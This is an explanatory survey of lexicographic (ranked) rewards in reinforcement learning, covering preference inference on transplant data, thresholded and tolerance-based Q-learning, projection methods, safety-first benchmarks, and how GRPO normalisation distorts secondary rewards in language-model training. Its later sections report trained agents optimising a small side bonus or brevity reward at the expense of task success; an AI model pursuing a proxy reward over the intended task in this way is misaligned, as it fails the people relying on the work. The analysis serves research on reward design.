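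Hüyük and colleagues applied LORI to about 2.45 million comparisons between patients on the American liver transplant waiting list in 2019. They measured need by how soon a patient would probably die without a transplant, and benefit by how many days a transplant would probably add. The method ranked need first, with a threshold of about 65 days. When two patients' needs differ by more than that, the one in greater need is the likely choice unless the other would gain thousands of extra days. When their needs tie, a difference in benefit becomes significant at about 33 days. In a model with a single reward, one day of need counted as much as about 1.6 days of benefit, however large the difference.

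The inferred ranking fits American practice, in which patients receive organ offers according to how sick they are and their doctors may then decline an organ in the hope of a better one. But under the fitted values, two patients with equal need tie on the first reward only about 42% of the time. Otherwise the model picks one at random, so even a patient with a far greater expected benefit is preferred only about 71% of the time.

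Hüyük and colleagues also tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment, where they knew the true objectives. The primary objective was to keep the average white blood cell count at 5 or above, and the secondary one was to shrink the tumour. LORI predicted 92.4% of new preferences correctly, compared with 89.1% for the single-reward method. This test favoured LORI because the researchers generated the preferences with the same kind of model that LORI fits. When they generated them with a single weighted reward instead, both methods predicted about 97% correctly.

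Low-ranked rewards had little influence even in LORI's own model. In another simulation, ten ranked rewards determined the choices, but fitting more than seven did not improve the predictions. A reward affects a comparison only if all the higher-ranked ones tie. If each tied 40% of the time, independently of the others, the third would affect 16% of comparisons and the tenth about 0.03%.

LORI compares options in pairs, so its preferences can form cycles like the one among the garden, hall and bridge. In the paper's example, which uses thresholds of 1, each of three options should beat the next with a probability above one half. With the stated consistency of α = 1, two of these probabilities are about 0.48, but with α = 3 all three exceed 0.6. Cycles may describe human choices realistically, but they leave an optimiser with no best option. To train treatment policies in the cancer simulation,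 the researchers capped each inferred reward, and the cap works as a fixed threshold.

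## Do reinforcement learning algorithms find the lexicographic optimum?

Some algorithms provably find the lexicographic optimum in small problems, where the learner can store a separate estimate for every action in every state and treats two values as tied only if they are equal. If the learner also treats nearly equal values as tied, it may never complete its main task. The proofs for neural networks need assumptions that practical networks don't meet, and in experiments lexicographic methods follow the designer's priority order only some of the time.

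### Filtering actions by value

The oldest of these methods extend Q-learning. For each state s and action a, a Q-learner stores an estimate Q(s, a) of the return from taking a in s and acting optimally afterwards. When the action earns a reward r and leads to state s′, the learner moves its estimate a little towards

r + γ max Q(s′, b)

where the maximum is over the next actions b. A learner with several objectives keeps a separate set of estimates for each.

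Gábor, Kalmár and Szepesvári introduced thresholded lexicographic Q-learning in 1998. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) describes how it works. The designer sets a threshold for every objective except the last, and the learner clips any estimate above the threshold down to it. In each state, the learner keeps the actions with the highest clipped estimate for the first objective, then narrows those in the same way using the second objective, and so on. If the delivery robot has a threshold of 0.94 for delivery, the hall and the garden both get 0.94 and tie, while the cellar keeps its 0.90.

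In their paper on lexicographic reinforcement learning, Skalse and colleagues use a tolerance τ instead of fixed thresholds. They describe the 1998 method as a version of theirs with zero tolerance, which fits if the thresholds are too high to clip anything. Their learner chooses an action as follows:

1. With a small probability, take a random action in order to explore.
2. Otherwise, keep every action whose first estimate is within τ of the best.
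3. Among those, keep every action whose second estimate is within τ of the best one left, and continue down the list.
4. Choose at random among the remaining actions.

The learner also applies these filters when it updates its estimates. For a lower-ranked objective, it takes the maximum only over actions that pass the filters for higher-ranked objectives. Without this restriction, the robot would estimate damage as if it could take the cellar later, even though the delivery filter would reject the cellar.

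### When the filter works exactly

Skalse and colleagues prove that their learner converges to a lexicographically optimal policy under five conditions:

1. The problem has finitely many states and actions.
2. All rewards are bounded.
3. Every discount factor is below 1, or every policy eventually ends the run.
4. The learning rates add up to infinity but their squares have a finite sum. The learner must therefore try every action in every state infinitely often.
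5. The tolerance τ is above zero and below the smallest difference |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a′)| between the true values of any two actions in the same state, for any objective i.

Taken literally, the fifth condition rules out ties. The hall and the garden have the same delivery chance, so the smallest difference is zero, and no τ can be both above zero and below it. The theorem would then cover only problems in which the first objective determines every choice. The condition makes sense if it refers to the smallest non-zero difference. The paper's supplement supports this reading, because it discusses how the learner should handle actions with exactly equal values.

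For the robot's three routes, the smallest non-zero difference is 0.05, between the cellar's delivery chance and that of the other two, so any τ below 0.05 works. Adding the courtyard route, which has a delivery chance of 0.949, would lower the limit to 0.001.

The proof covers the objectives one at a time, in order of priority. The estimates for the first objective converge as in ordinary Q-learning. With τ = 0.01, once every delivery estimate is within 0.005 of its true value, the filter always keeps the hall and the garden and rejects the cellar. From then on, learning about damage is ordinary Q-learning on a smaller problem that contains only the tied routes. The same argument applies to the third objective, and so on.

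Skalse and colleagues call the fifth condition "quite strong", because a designer generally can't know the smallest difference in advance. They suggest starting with a larger tolerance and reducing it to zero very slowly. If it shrinks faster than the estimates converge, tied actions may look different forever. After the robot has tried each route n times, the difference between its delivery estimates for the hall and the garden has a standard deviation of about 0.31/√n. A tolerance of 1/n soon becomes far smaller than this. A tolerance of 1/n^0.25 shrinks more slowly, and after a million trips on each route it is about 0.032, 100 times the standard deviation but still below 0.05. Skalse and colleagues expect such schedules to work in practice but don't prove it.

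The tolerance can also be a percentage of the best estimate, which helps if the designer doesn't know the scale of the rewards. Another option is to store the estimates as low-precision numbers, so that rounding creates the ties.

### What a larger tolerance can cost

If a designer can't meet the fifth condition, a weaker guarantee still limits the loss on the first objective. In the limit,

J₁(π*) − J₁(π) ≤ τ/(1 − γ)

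where π* is a lexicographically optimal policy and π is the learned one. This is the same limit as for slack on each decision. With a tolerance of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the loss can reach 1.0. To keep the loss below 0.01, the designer would need a tolerance of 0.0001.

A loss of 1.0 is small if the robot can earn up to 1 on every step, because its return can then reach 100. But in a task that gives a reward of 1 for a single success, it is the whole return. Suppose a robot stands at an exit and earns 1 for leaving. Leaving now is worth 1, and waiting one step first is worth 0.99, so both actions pass the filter. If the second objective penalizes movement, the robot waits. It faces the same choice on every later step, so it never leaves and earns nothing.

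The second objective has the same bound, but the third and later objectives have none. Suppose the robot's third objective is to avoid noise, and a new route over the roof has a delivery chance of 0.945, damage of 0.5 and noise of 1,000. With τ = 0.01, the roof passes the delivery filter and does less damage than the garden, so the robot takes it without comparing noise. It loses only 0.005 on delivery, but its noise rises from the garden's 0 to 1,000.

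### Why thresholds can keep a robot from its goal

Tercan and Prabhu show this kind of failure in an ordinary task, where a robot should reach an exit and, if possible, avoid bad tiles. In their maze, the direct path takes two steps and crosses a bad tile. The designer wants the robot to take a detour, which takes four steps and avoids the tile. The first objective gives a reward, say 1, only at the exit, and the second subtracts 5 for each bad tile.

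With the clipped estimates of the 1998 method, only the final step onto the exit can reach the threshold, because any earlier action is worth at most γ times the threshold. The robot therefore compares earlier actions only by how soon they lead to the exit, and walks straight across the bad tile. Without the discount, every action reaches the threshold, because the robot could still get to the exit afterwards. Only the bad tiles then affect its choices, and it can avoid them by staying still.

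A tolerance doesn't solve the problem either. With γ = 0.99, the relevant values for the first objective are:

| Position | Action | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Go straight | 0.990 |
| Start | Walk into the wall and stay put | 0.980 |
| Start | Begin the detour | 0.970 |
| Last cell of the detour | Step onto the exit | 1.000 |
| Last cell of the detour | Walk into the wall and stay put | 0.990 |

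The tolerance must be at least 0.0197 to allow the detour, but below 0.01 to rule out staying put in the last cell. Tercan and Prabhu calculate that a single tolerance can satisfy both requirements only if the discount factor, which designers usually set close to 1, is below about 0.62.

With a tolerance of 0.02, stepping onto the exit and staying put both pass the first filter, and neither crosses a bad tile, so they also tie on the second objective. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list might walk into the wall forever, while one that breaks them at random would wander until it happened to leave.

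Consulting the first objective again to break this last tie would not help, because at the start the robot would then prefer staying put, at 0.980, to beginning the detour, at 0.970. The value of 0.980 holds only if the robot goes straight on its next step, which its second objective will prevent. The underlying problem is that the estimates for the first objective are calculated as if the robot will later act on that objective alone. Tercan and Prabhu tried a related method, which returns to the first objective after applying a threshold to the second, and found it very sensitive to both thresholds.

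They also tried estimating the value of the actions the robot would actually take. In one version, the policy kept oscillating. In another, staying put looked acceptable as long as the robot planned to leave on the next step. Once the robot began staying put, the estimated value of staying fell until the filter rejected it, and the cycle began again. The convergence theorem of Skalse and colleagues avoids this problem because its tolerance is small enough to admit only true ties, so the robot never gives up anything on the first objective.

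Even if the robot always reaches the exit, a single tolerance may permit the wrong detours. Suppose the direct path through a longer maze takes ten steps and crosses four rows of bad tiles, and avoiding any row takes two extra steps. The penalty is 5 for crossing the first or last row and 4 for crossing either middle row. A designer who can allow only four extra steps would want the robot to avoid the first and last rows. But with γ = 0.99, the last detour lowers the value by 0.0197 and the first by only 0.0182, because the exit is further from the first row and so more heavily discounted there. A tolerance that permits the last detour therefore permits all four.

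### Rewards already received and chance events

Another problem arises when the first objective gives rewards or penalties before the end of an episode. Suppose a driver has a toll budget of 50 and has already spent 40. Whether a road that costs 15 is acceptable depends on the earlier spending, but a learner that considers only future tolls ignores it. Tercan and Prabhu report that Vamplew and others showed in 2011 that thresholded Q-learning fails on such objectives.

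One remedy is to include the remaining budget in the state. Tercan and Prabhu show how a designer can then combine the two objectives into a single reward, which ordinary algorithms can optimise. Learning takes longer in the larger state space, and the new reward may discourage exploration until the learner finds a way to stay within its budget. With several constraints, the designer must also find out how many the learner can satisfy together. Adding them one at a time would answer this in principle, but it is hard to tell an impossible set from one that is taking a long time to learn.

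Chance events create a similar difficulty. Suppose the robot is equally likely to start at a near or a far depot, and the designer wants it to deliver with an overall probability of at least 0.9 while doing as little damage as possible.

| Depot | Option | Chance of delivery | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | A | 1.0 | 3 |
| Near | B | 0.9 | 1 |
| Far | A | 0.9 | 10 |
| Far | B | 0.8 | 0 |

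A thresholded Q-learner applies the threshold of 0.9 separately at each depot. It chooses B at the near depot and A at the far one, for an average delivery chance of 0.9 and average damage of 5.5. The opposite choices give the same average delivery chance but average damage of 1.5. The robot can't find them by checking each state against the same threshold, because they offset a poor chance at one depot with a good chance at the other. A strict ranking doesn't have this problem, because maximising the overall delivery chance requires maximising it at both depots.

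### Adjusting weights during training

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters directly, so they can measure each objective over the whole task instead of filtering actions one state at a time. Skalse and colleagues' version first trains on the first objective until its return J₁ stops improving at some level k₁. It then maximises J₂ while keeping J₁ at or above k₁ − τ. To do this, it combines them into

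J₂ + λ(J₁ − k₁ + τ)

where λ is a weight called a Lagrange multiplier. The policy moves in the direction that increases this sum. If J₁ falls below k₁ − τ, the algorithm raises λ, and otherwise it lowers λ, though never below zero. A third objective adds another multiplier, and so on.

For the delivery robot, J₁ is the delivery chance and J₂ is minus the damage. If λ starts at zero, the cellar has the higher combined score because it causes no damage. The delivery chance then falls below its limit, so λ rises. Once λ passes 20, the garden has the higher combined score. The algorithm maximises a weighted sum at each moment, but it also searches for the weight, so the designer doesn't need to know this threshold in advance.

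Training the objectives one after another can be slow, so the algorithm trains them simultaneously at different speeds. The policy adjusts fastest to the first objective, the multipliers adjust more slowly, and the policy adjusts slowest to the second objective. In theory, the ratio of each speed to the next faster one shrinks to zero, so each part of the algorithm updates as if the faster parts had already converged. In practice, this separation develops slowly. If two learning rates after t steps are t^−0.6 and t^−0.8, the slower one is still about a sixteenth of the faster one after a million steps.

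Skalse and colleagues prove that this scheme inherits the guarantees of the single-objective algorithm it builds on. For instance, if that algorithm reaches a local optimum, the ranked version reaches a local lexicographic optimum, up to an error that depends on what the networks can represent. In the proof, they assume, with too little support, that if gradient ascent can optimise each objective, it can also optimise a weighted sum of them. That isn't true of functions in general, since two functions with one peak each can add up to a function with two. But a weighted sum of returns with the same discount factor is the return for the same weighted sum of their rewards, so an algorithm that works for every reward also works for the sum.

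### Protecting earlier objectives by projection

Tercan and Prabhu's Lexicographic Projection Algorithm (LPA) uses thresholds but no multipliers. At each step, it finds the first objective that is still below its threshold and computes that objective's gradient. If following the gradient would harm a higher-ranked objective, the algorithm instead follows the closest direction that wouldn't.

Moving at right angles to the first objective's gradient might seem safe, but it is safe only for infinitely small steps. Suppose the first objective is −x² − y² and the current point is (1, 0), where its gradient points towards the origin. A step of length s at right angles to the gradient lowers the objective by s². LPA therefore tilts the step towards the protected gradient by at least an angle Δ, so the permitted directions form a cone around that gradient. A tilt of exactly Δ changes the objective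 by

2s sin Δ − s²

The higher-ranked objective doesn't fall for steps up to about 0.07 when Δ = 2°, or up to 1 when Δ = 30°. A larger angle allows larger steps without lowering it, but leaves less room to improve the lower-ranked objective.

For smooth, concave objectives and small enough steps, Tercan and Prabhu prove that each step improves the current objective without lowering those already above their thresholds. Progress stops when no permitted direction improves the current objective, which may happen before the algorithm reaches the lexicographic optimum. They tested the algorithm on two concave functions of two variables, with a threshold of −0.5 on the first. The second function ended at −0.580, or at −0.554 when the algorithm protected the first only near its threshold. Both values are below the best that satisfies the threshold, about −0.438. The step size of 0.2 may be partly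 responsible, since the proof uses a limit of about 0.12 for these functions.

*LPPG-RL*, a 2026 conference paper by Qiu, Wang and colleagues, uses a projection without thresholds. Its algorithm finds the direction closest to the lowest-ranked objective's gradient that doesn't lower any higher-ranked objective, at least for very small steps. This can succeed where a weighted sum fails. With −x² as the primary objective and x as the secondary one, the lexicographic optimum is 0, but every fixed positive weight moves the solution away from it. From 0, the projection method may take one step to the right, because the primary gradient is zero there. The two gradients then conflict, and the algorithm follows the primary one back towards 0.

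But a direction that doesn't lower the first objective may not improve it. If the first objective's gradient is (1, 0) and the second's is (−1, 1), the direction closest to the second gradient that doesn't lower the first objective is (0, 1), which makes no progress on the first. A policy could get faster while remaining at a poor level of safety. To prevent this, the algorithm picks a random number N before each update, considers only the N highest-ranked objectives, and follows the gradient of the Nth. With three objectives, about a third of the updates consider only the first.

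### What the proofs assume about networks

The convergence theorem for filtered Q-learning applies to tables, in which changing one estimate does not change the others. A neural network shares its parameters across states, so an update in one state also changes the estimates in others, and some errors may never disappear. If a network permanently overestimates the hall's delivery chance by 0.02, a robot with a tolerance of 0.01 will never treat the hall and the garden as tied.

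Skalse and colleagues prove that the policy-gradient scheme converges for ranked versions of two standard algorithms. Advantage actor-critic (A2C) trains a policy alongside a critic that estimates values. Its ranked version, LA2C, reaches a local optimum if the critic is a linear function of independent features. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) limits how far each update can change the policy. Its ranked version, LPPO, reaches a global optimum, but the proof requires two-layer networks that can represent the true values exactly, and the remaining error approaches zero only as the networks become infinitely wide.

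Tercan and Prabhu's proof requires concave objectives, and a policy's return generally isn't a concave function of a network's parameters. Qiu and colleagues need only smooth objectives, but they limit the step size to

2(gᵢ · d) / (Lᵢ‖d‖²)

for every objective i, where gᵢ is the objective's gradient, d is the chosen direction and Lᵢ measures how quickly the gradient changes. When two objectives conflict, the projection often makes d perpendicular to one of the gradients. Then gᵢ · d is zero, so the permitted step size is zero too. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the case for which the algorithm was designed, and the tilt in Tercan and Prabhu's method is one way to avoid this.

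Skalse and colleagues' tabular experiments also depart from their theorem's assumptions. They used a constant learning rate of 0.01, which violates the fourth condition, and explored on 5% of steps throughout, although the theorem requires exploration to fall to zero.

### Tests with safety ranked first

Skalse and colleagues first measured how learning time grows with the number of objectives. They generated random problems with 256 or 512 states and four actions, and recorded how long each algorithm took to reach a stable average reward. The time grew more slowly than the number of objectives, which they consider encouraging for larger problems. But a stable reward doesn't show that the learner found the lexicographic optimum. The first few objectives may also determine most choices in random problems, so adding more may have little effect.

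They then ranked a safety cost first and reward second in three simulated environments, with ten runs of each algorithm. The algorithms that used this ranking were LA2C, LPPO and LDQN, which is a neural-network version of filtered Q-learning. They compared these with three algorithms that keep the cost below a fixed limit, including RCPO, and with two standard algorithms, A2C and DQN.

In CartSafe, an agent balances a pole on a cart and is penalized if the cart leaves a safe region. All three lexicographic algorithms learned fairly safe policies. LDQN earned about as much reward as the standard algorithms, while LA2C and LPPO reduced penalties further but earned less reward. LDQN's results changed only gradually as its tolerance varied from 0 to 1.

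In GridNav, an agent crosses a large grid to reach a goal without entering unsafe squares, and on each step it has a 10% chance of moving in a random direction. LDQN was the safest algorithm but earned no reward. LA2C and LPPO earned the most and were about as safe as RCPO. Under a strict lexicographic order, LDQN's greater safety outranks any amount of reward the others earned, and its policy may even be optimal. If every trip to the goal carries some risk of slipping onto an unsafe square, the safest policy is to stay away from those squares and give up the goal.

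In Intersection, an agent drives a car through dense traffic, with a reward of 10 for reaching its destination and a penalty of 1 for each collision. The agents trained with each algorithm collided about as often as one that acts at random, but their reward still rose during training. Among the algorithms with a safety objective, LA2C and RCPO achieved the highest reward, roughly matching the standard algorithms. Skalse and colleagues conclude that when the first objective is too difficult, the ranked algorithms "fail gracefully by optimising the second objective".

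That description fits only if no policy could have caused fewer collisions. In that case, the policies tied on safety and the algorithms were right to optimize reward next. If a safer policy existed, the algorithms failed on the designer's top-ranked objective, and the rising reward made the failure harder to notice. The algorithms can't distinguish these cases. The multiplier method protects the level at which the first objective stops improving, whether that level is the best possible or training has merely stalled. The filtering method keeps every action if their collision estimates are too similar to separate. RCPO, which uses a constraint instead of a ranking, behaved in much the same way, so the result isn't an advantage specific to ranked objectives. A designer who ranked collisions first would probably prefer a warning that training had made no progress on them.

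### Tests of the projection methods

Tercan and Prabhu tested their projection method on two kinds of maze on which thresholded Q-learning fails. They trained each policy network with ten random seeds and counted a seed as successful if the trained policy succeeded in 90% of 100 episodes.

The method succeeded on 7 of the 10 seeds when the first objective was to avoid bad tiles and the second was to finish quickly, and on 4 of the 10 when the first was to reach the exit and the second was to avoid bad tiles. It can therefore solve both tasks, but these results don't show that it does so reliably. With so few seeds, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 35% to 93% for the first task and 12% to 74% for the second.

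In another benchmark, an agent moves through a binary tree to one of 32 fruits, each with different amounts of six nutrients. The designer's ranking and thresholds determine which fruit is best. In results averaged over three seeds, the projection method could find the best fruit with a suitable angle Δ, but it failed with Δ = 0, as did thresholded Q-learning. With the projection method, the designer no longer has to choose weights for the six nutrients, but must find an angle that works.

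Qiu and colleagues compared their method, LPPG, with LPA and LPPO in a simulated navigation task. The agent must stay on the map, avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, in that order of priority. Two other versions of the task add a second goal and differ in which goal ranks higher. The table lists average returns over ten seeds after a million training steps, from the highest-priority objective to the lowest. A return of 0 on the second objective means the agent avoided the obstacle.

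| Method | One goal | Two goals | Two goals, order reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPA | (100, −19, 714) | (98, 0, 631, 246) | (97, 0, 603, −39) |
| LPPO | (100, −20, 740) | (100, −10, 753, 382) | (100, −10, 785, 197) |
| LPPG without random N | (100, −12, 704) | (98, 0, 199, 604) | (98, 0, 258, 612) |
| LPPG | (98, 0, 427) | (96, 0, 587, 459) | (97, 0, 591, 426) |

With one goal, LPA and LPPO earned more reward from it than LPPG did, but they hit the obstacle, and avoiding the obstacle ranks higher than reaching the goal. With two goals, LPPG without the random choice of N collected most of its reward from the lower-ranked goal. Qiu and colleagues explain that its early trips covered only a small area, so it had poor estimates for the rest of the map and kept returning to the same place. Full LPPG was the only method to complete every task in all three versions.

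Yet full LPPG ranks last in every column under a strict lexicographic comparison of these averages. With one goal, it scores 98 for staying on the map and the others score 100, which settles the ranking before the obstacle is considered. With two goals, its first entry is again the lowest, at 96. In the reversed version, it ties with LPA on the first two entries but scores lower on the third, 591 to 603. Qiu and colleagues plausibly attribute the missing points for staying on the map to leftover exploration noise, and they judge the methods by whether they completed each task. That is a sensible way to choose a navigation policy, but it treats all returns above some level as equal, so it uses a thresholded order instead of the strict one.

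## How do ranked rewards behave in language-model training?

Developers who train a language model on several rewards often use a gate. A secondary reward, such as one for brevity, then counts only if the answer has earned the primary reward, usually by being correct. A gate stops a short wrong answer from outscoring a long correct one, but it doesn't guarantee that training puts correctness first. GRPO, a common training method, compares several answers to each question and rescales their rewards within that group. When all the answers are correct, the rescaling gives the secondary reward full influence, however small its weight.

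### Gated rewards

Let c be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, s a brevity score between 0 and 1, and w its weight. The two simplest ways to combine them are

gate: r = c(1 + ws)

plain sum: r = c + ws

If w is between 0 and 1, the plain sum and the gate both rank every correct answer above every wrong one, and shorter correct answers above longer ones. The plain sum also ranks shorter wrong answers above longer ones, as a lexicographic order would, while the gate gives all wrong answers 0.

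*APR* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate to discourage models from repeatedly checking an answer they have already reached. The reward is c(1 − βL), where c is the correctness score (zero for a wrong answer), β is the penalty per token, and L is the number of tokens written after the answer first appears. Correct answers rank above wrong ones only while βL is below 1. At β = 0.0005, one of the two values the paper tests, a correct answer followed by more than 2,000 redundant tokens earns less than a wrong answer.

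Some designs put format first. *WideSeek-R1* (2026), which trains a system to gather information from the web, gives 0 to any answer in an invalid format. Otherwise, it adds rewards for accuracy, format and tool use, and subtracts a length penalty. *FEVO* (2025), on financial reasoning, gives −2 for a bad format. In the right format, a wrong answer gets −1.5 and a correct one gets 2, so a correct answer in a bad format scores below a wrong answer in a good one. *TritonRL* (2025), which trains models to write code for graphics processors, describes a mixed design that rewards only valid code, using a weighted sum of correctness and speed. Other secondary rewards are simple bonuses, such as the 0.1 in *Magistral* (2025) for reasoning in the user's language.

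*CAS* (2026) comes closest to a full lexicographic order. Its reward for a question-answering system depends on correctness first and format second:

| Answer | Format | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Valid | 1 |
| Correct | Invalid | 0.8 |
| Wrong | Valid | 0.2 |
| Wrong | Invalid, but the answer is marked | 0.1 |
| Wrong | Invalid, and the answer is not marked | 0 |

A reward that its designers call lexicographic may not always rank primary criteria above secondary ones. *EvoIdeator* (2026) scores research ideas on five primary and four secondary yes-or-no items. If an idea meets at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it meets. An idea that meets two primary and all four secondary items therefore receives 6, but one that meets all five primary items receives only 5.

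### How group normalisation cancels the weight

Within each group of answers to a question, GRPO gives answer i the advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. If every answer is correct, the rewards are 1 + wsᵢ. Their mean is 1 + ws̄, where s̄ is the average brevity score, and their standard deviation is wσ, where σ is the standard deviation of the brevity scores. So

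Aᵢ = w(sᵢ − s̄) / (wσ) = (sᵢ − s̄) / σ

The weight cancels. Suppose four answers have brevity scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. The table gives each answer's advantage when all four are correct and when only the shortest and longest are correct.

| Weight w | All four correct | Only the first and last correct |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.056, −0.999, −0.999, 0.943 |
| 0.001 | 1.34, 0.45, −0.45, −1.34 | 1.001, −1.000, −1.000, 0.999 |

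In the mixed group, the difference between right and wrong answers accounts for nearly all of the standard deviation. The shortest answer leads the longest by 0.11 when w = 0.1 and by 0.001 when w = 0.001. In the all-correct group, it leads by 2.68 at either weight.

In practice, programs add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so an extremely small weight shrinks the advantages. With a constant of 10⁻⁶, a weight of about 0.0000045 would halve the advantages in the all-correct group.

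Chang and colleagues derive the same cancellation for their penalty. Their choice of β still affected the results over a whole training run, as one would expect if many groups were mixed. The smaller of their two values gave 4.0% higher accuracy and a 4.4% smaller reduction in length.

Normalisation therefore approximates a lexicographic order within each group, even if the designer only wanted a weighted sum. Brevity decides only when the answers are equally correct. This is a problem for designers who use the sizes of rewards to express priorities, as *Plan-R1* (2025) points out for vehicle planning. A designer can keep a multiplier from cancelling by applying it after normalisation, as *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* does with a multiplier that varies by question.

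### A tie in the sample may not be a real tie

A model that answers a question correctly four times in a row may still sometimes get it wrong. At a success rate of 90%, about 66% of groups of four answers contain no mistake. In those groups, GRPO rewards brevity at full strength even if brevity sometimes causes mistakes.

Suppose a model gives both short and long answers to a question. Long answers are always correct and have a brevity score of 0. Short answers are correct 90% of the time and have a brevity score of 1. A lexicographic order with correctness first selects the long answers. A gated reward gives 0 to an incorrect answer and 1 plus w times the brevity score to a correct one. It also favors long answers if w is below about 0.11, because a long answer earns 1 and a short one earns 0.9(1 + w) on average.

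If the tiny constant is ignored, GRPO with groups of four favours the short answers at any positive weight. About 81% of the groups contain only correct answers. Averaged over all groups, these push towards short answers nearly eight times as strongly as groups with a mistake push the other way. The net push still favours short answers as they become more common, so training ends with only short answers, and accuracy falls from 95% to 90%.

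Two common methods avoid this. Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so w keeps its intended size. DAPO, another variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares the three methods. In the example, either change makes training favour long answers if w is small. But DAPO's filter also removes the brevity reward from questions the model always answers correctly, where shortening is safest.

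Chang and colleagues chose DAPO partly because of the cancellation. DAPO took 50 steps to reach the accuracy that GRPO reached in 250. The team attributes the speed mainly to DAPO's separate penalty for overlong answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

The problem also remains when almost no answers tie. If 15 of 16 answers are correct, being correct puts an answer only 1/16 above the average reward, and a modest length penalty can push it below that average. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) therefore sets its penalty so that a correct answer of average length should keep a non-negative advantage.

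### Amplified noise

Dividing by the standard deviation also amplifies differences that nobody intended to reward. Suppose four equally good answers receive scores of 0.802, 0.801, 0.799 and 0.798 from an imperfect grader. Their advantages are 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, about as large as they would be if the answers differed in quality. Random errors partly cancel over many questions, but a grader's slight, consistent preference for certain phrases does not.

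*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves a lower bound on the noise in GRPO's gradient estimates that is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards. In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards improved both the quality and the variety of answers when the reward came from a learned model of human preferences, but made little difference when the rewards were exact.

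A deliberate secondary reward can have the same effect as noise. *Learning When to Think* (2026) considers a reward that shrinks by a tiny factor with each reasoning token. When every answer in a group is correct, the rewards differ only slightly, but GRPO divides by their standard deviation, which gives these differences as much influence as the difference between right and wrong in a mixed group. Training effort then goes into small savings in length instead of harder problems, so the paper drops the division.

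The division can even distort training on a single reward. *AlphaBet* (2026) trained GLM-4.5-Air to forecast events, using scores that are highest on average when the model reports its true probabilities. With the division, the forecasts became overconfident and scored worse, but the accuracy of the model's top prediction hardly changed.

### When every answer is wrong

When the rewards are simply added together and every answer in a group is wrong, only the secondary reward distinguishes one answer from another. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on household tasks in a text game, with a reward of 10 for success and 0 for failure. Agents also received a small bonus for becoming better at predicting what they would observe next. The bonus could add at most 0.1 over a whole task, so it seemed far too small to outweigh the reward for success.

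By the end of training, the agents predicted almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Their success rate was 0% or 1% whether the bonus's weight was 0.1, 0.03 or 0.01. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents trained without the bonus.

Early in training, many groups contained only failures, so the bonus could supply most of the differences among their rewards. The software also normalised the rewards of individual steps together, up to 200 at a time, which allows a single advantage to reach about 14, compared with less than 2 in a group of four values. A gate would have removed the bonus from failed attempts, defeating its purpose of helping agents that rarely succeed.

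Length penalties on wrong answers may cause similar failures. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with various length rewards, using groups of 16. Training eventually collapsed under all eight methods that applied a continuous length term to wrong answers, as answers became much shorter and accuracy fell. It collapsed under only one of the six methods that gave length rewards only to correct answers or used a simple cutoff.

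Their explanation is less secure than this pattern. They argue that the advantages of wrong answers can grow without limit as the answers' lengths become similar, but their calculation for two answers always gives advantages of 1 and −1. In a group of 16, no advantage can exceed about 3.9. The formula printed for some of their tests also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward, although their analysis treats it as a length penalty. Training did collapse with a simpler reward that does penalize length, c − 0.3ℓ/L for an answer of ℓ tokens and a maximum of L. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark fell from 88.8% to 68.0%.

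The one collapse among the gated methods matters more for ranked rewards. Lee and colleagues ran the same gated reward twice, with different random seeds:

| Model | MATH-500 accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 88.8% | 5,553 |
| Gated reward, first seed | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| Gated reward, second seed | 59.6% | 591 |
| Gated reward with adaptive weight | 88.4% | 2,134 |

The adaptive method lowers the weight on brevity when accuracy falls and adjusts its length target as answers get shorter. It kept nearly all the original accuracy, but having so few seeds makes it hard to know how reliably the method prevents collapse.

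### Normalising each reward separately

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, addresses a different weakness of GRPO. GRPO gives two answers with total rewards of 0 and 1 the same advantages as two answers with totals of 0 and 2, so an answer that meets two goals gets no more credit than one that meets a single goal. GDPO normalises each reward separately within the group, multiplies each result by its weight, and adds them up. It then rescales the totals across the whole batch of questions. When every answer in a group is correct, correctness contributes nothing and the brevity term is proportional to w, so the weight no longer cancels.

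But separate normalisation also strengthens the secondary reward in mixed groups. Suppose two of the four answers from the earlier brevity example are correct, including the one that scored 0.3, and two are wrong, including the one that scored 0.9. With a weight of 1, a plain sum gives the long correct answer 1.3 and the short wrong one 0.9. GDPO gives the correct answer 1 − 1.34 = −0.34 and the wrong one −1 + 1.34 = 0.34, so the wrong answer ranks higher. The batch step that follows doesn't change their order. A gate on the brevity score prevents wrong answers from overtaking correct ones, because wrong answers then get the lowest score on both rewards.

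In their mathematics tests, Liu and colleagues trained three models with a plain length reward, which was 1 for answers of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for longer ones. They also trained one of the three, DeepSeek-R1-7B, with a gated version. These are its results on AIME, a set of difficult competition problems:

| Training | Accuracy | Answers over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
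| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

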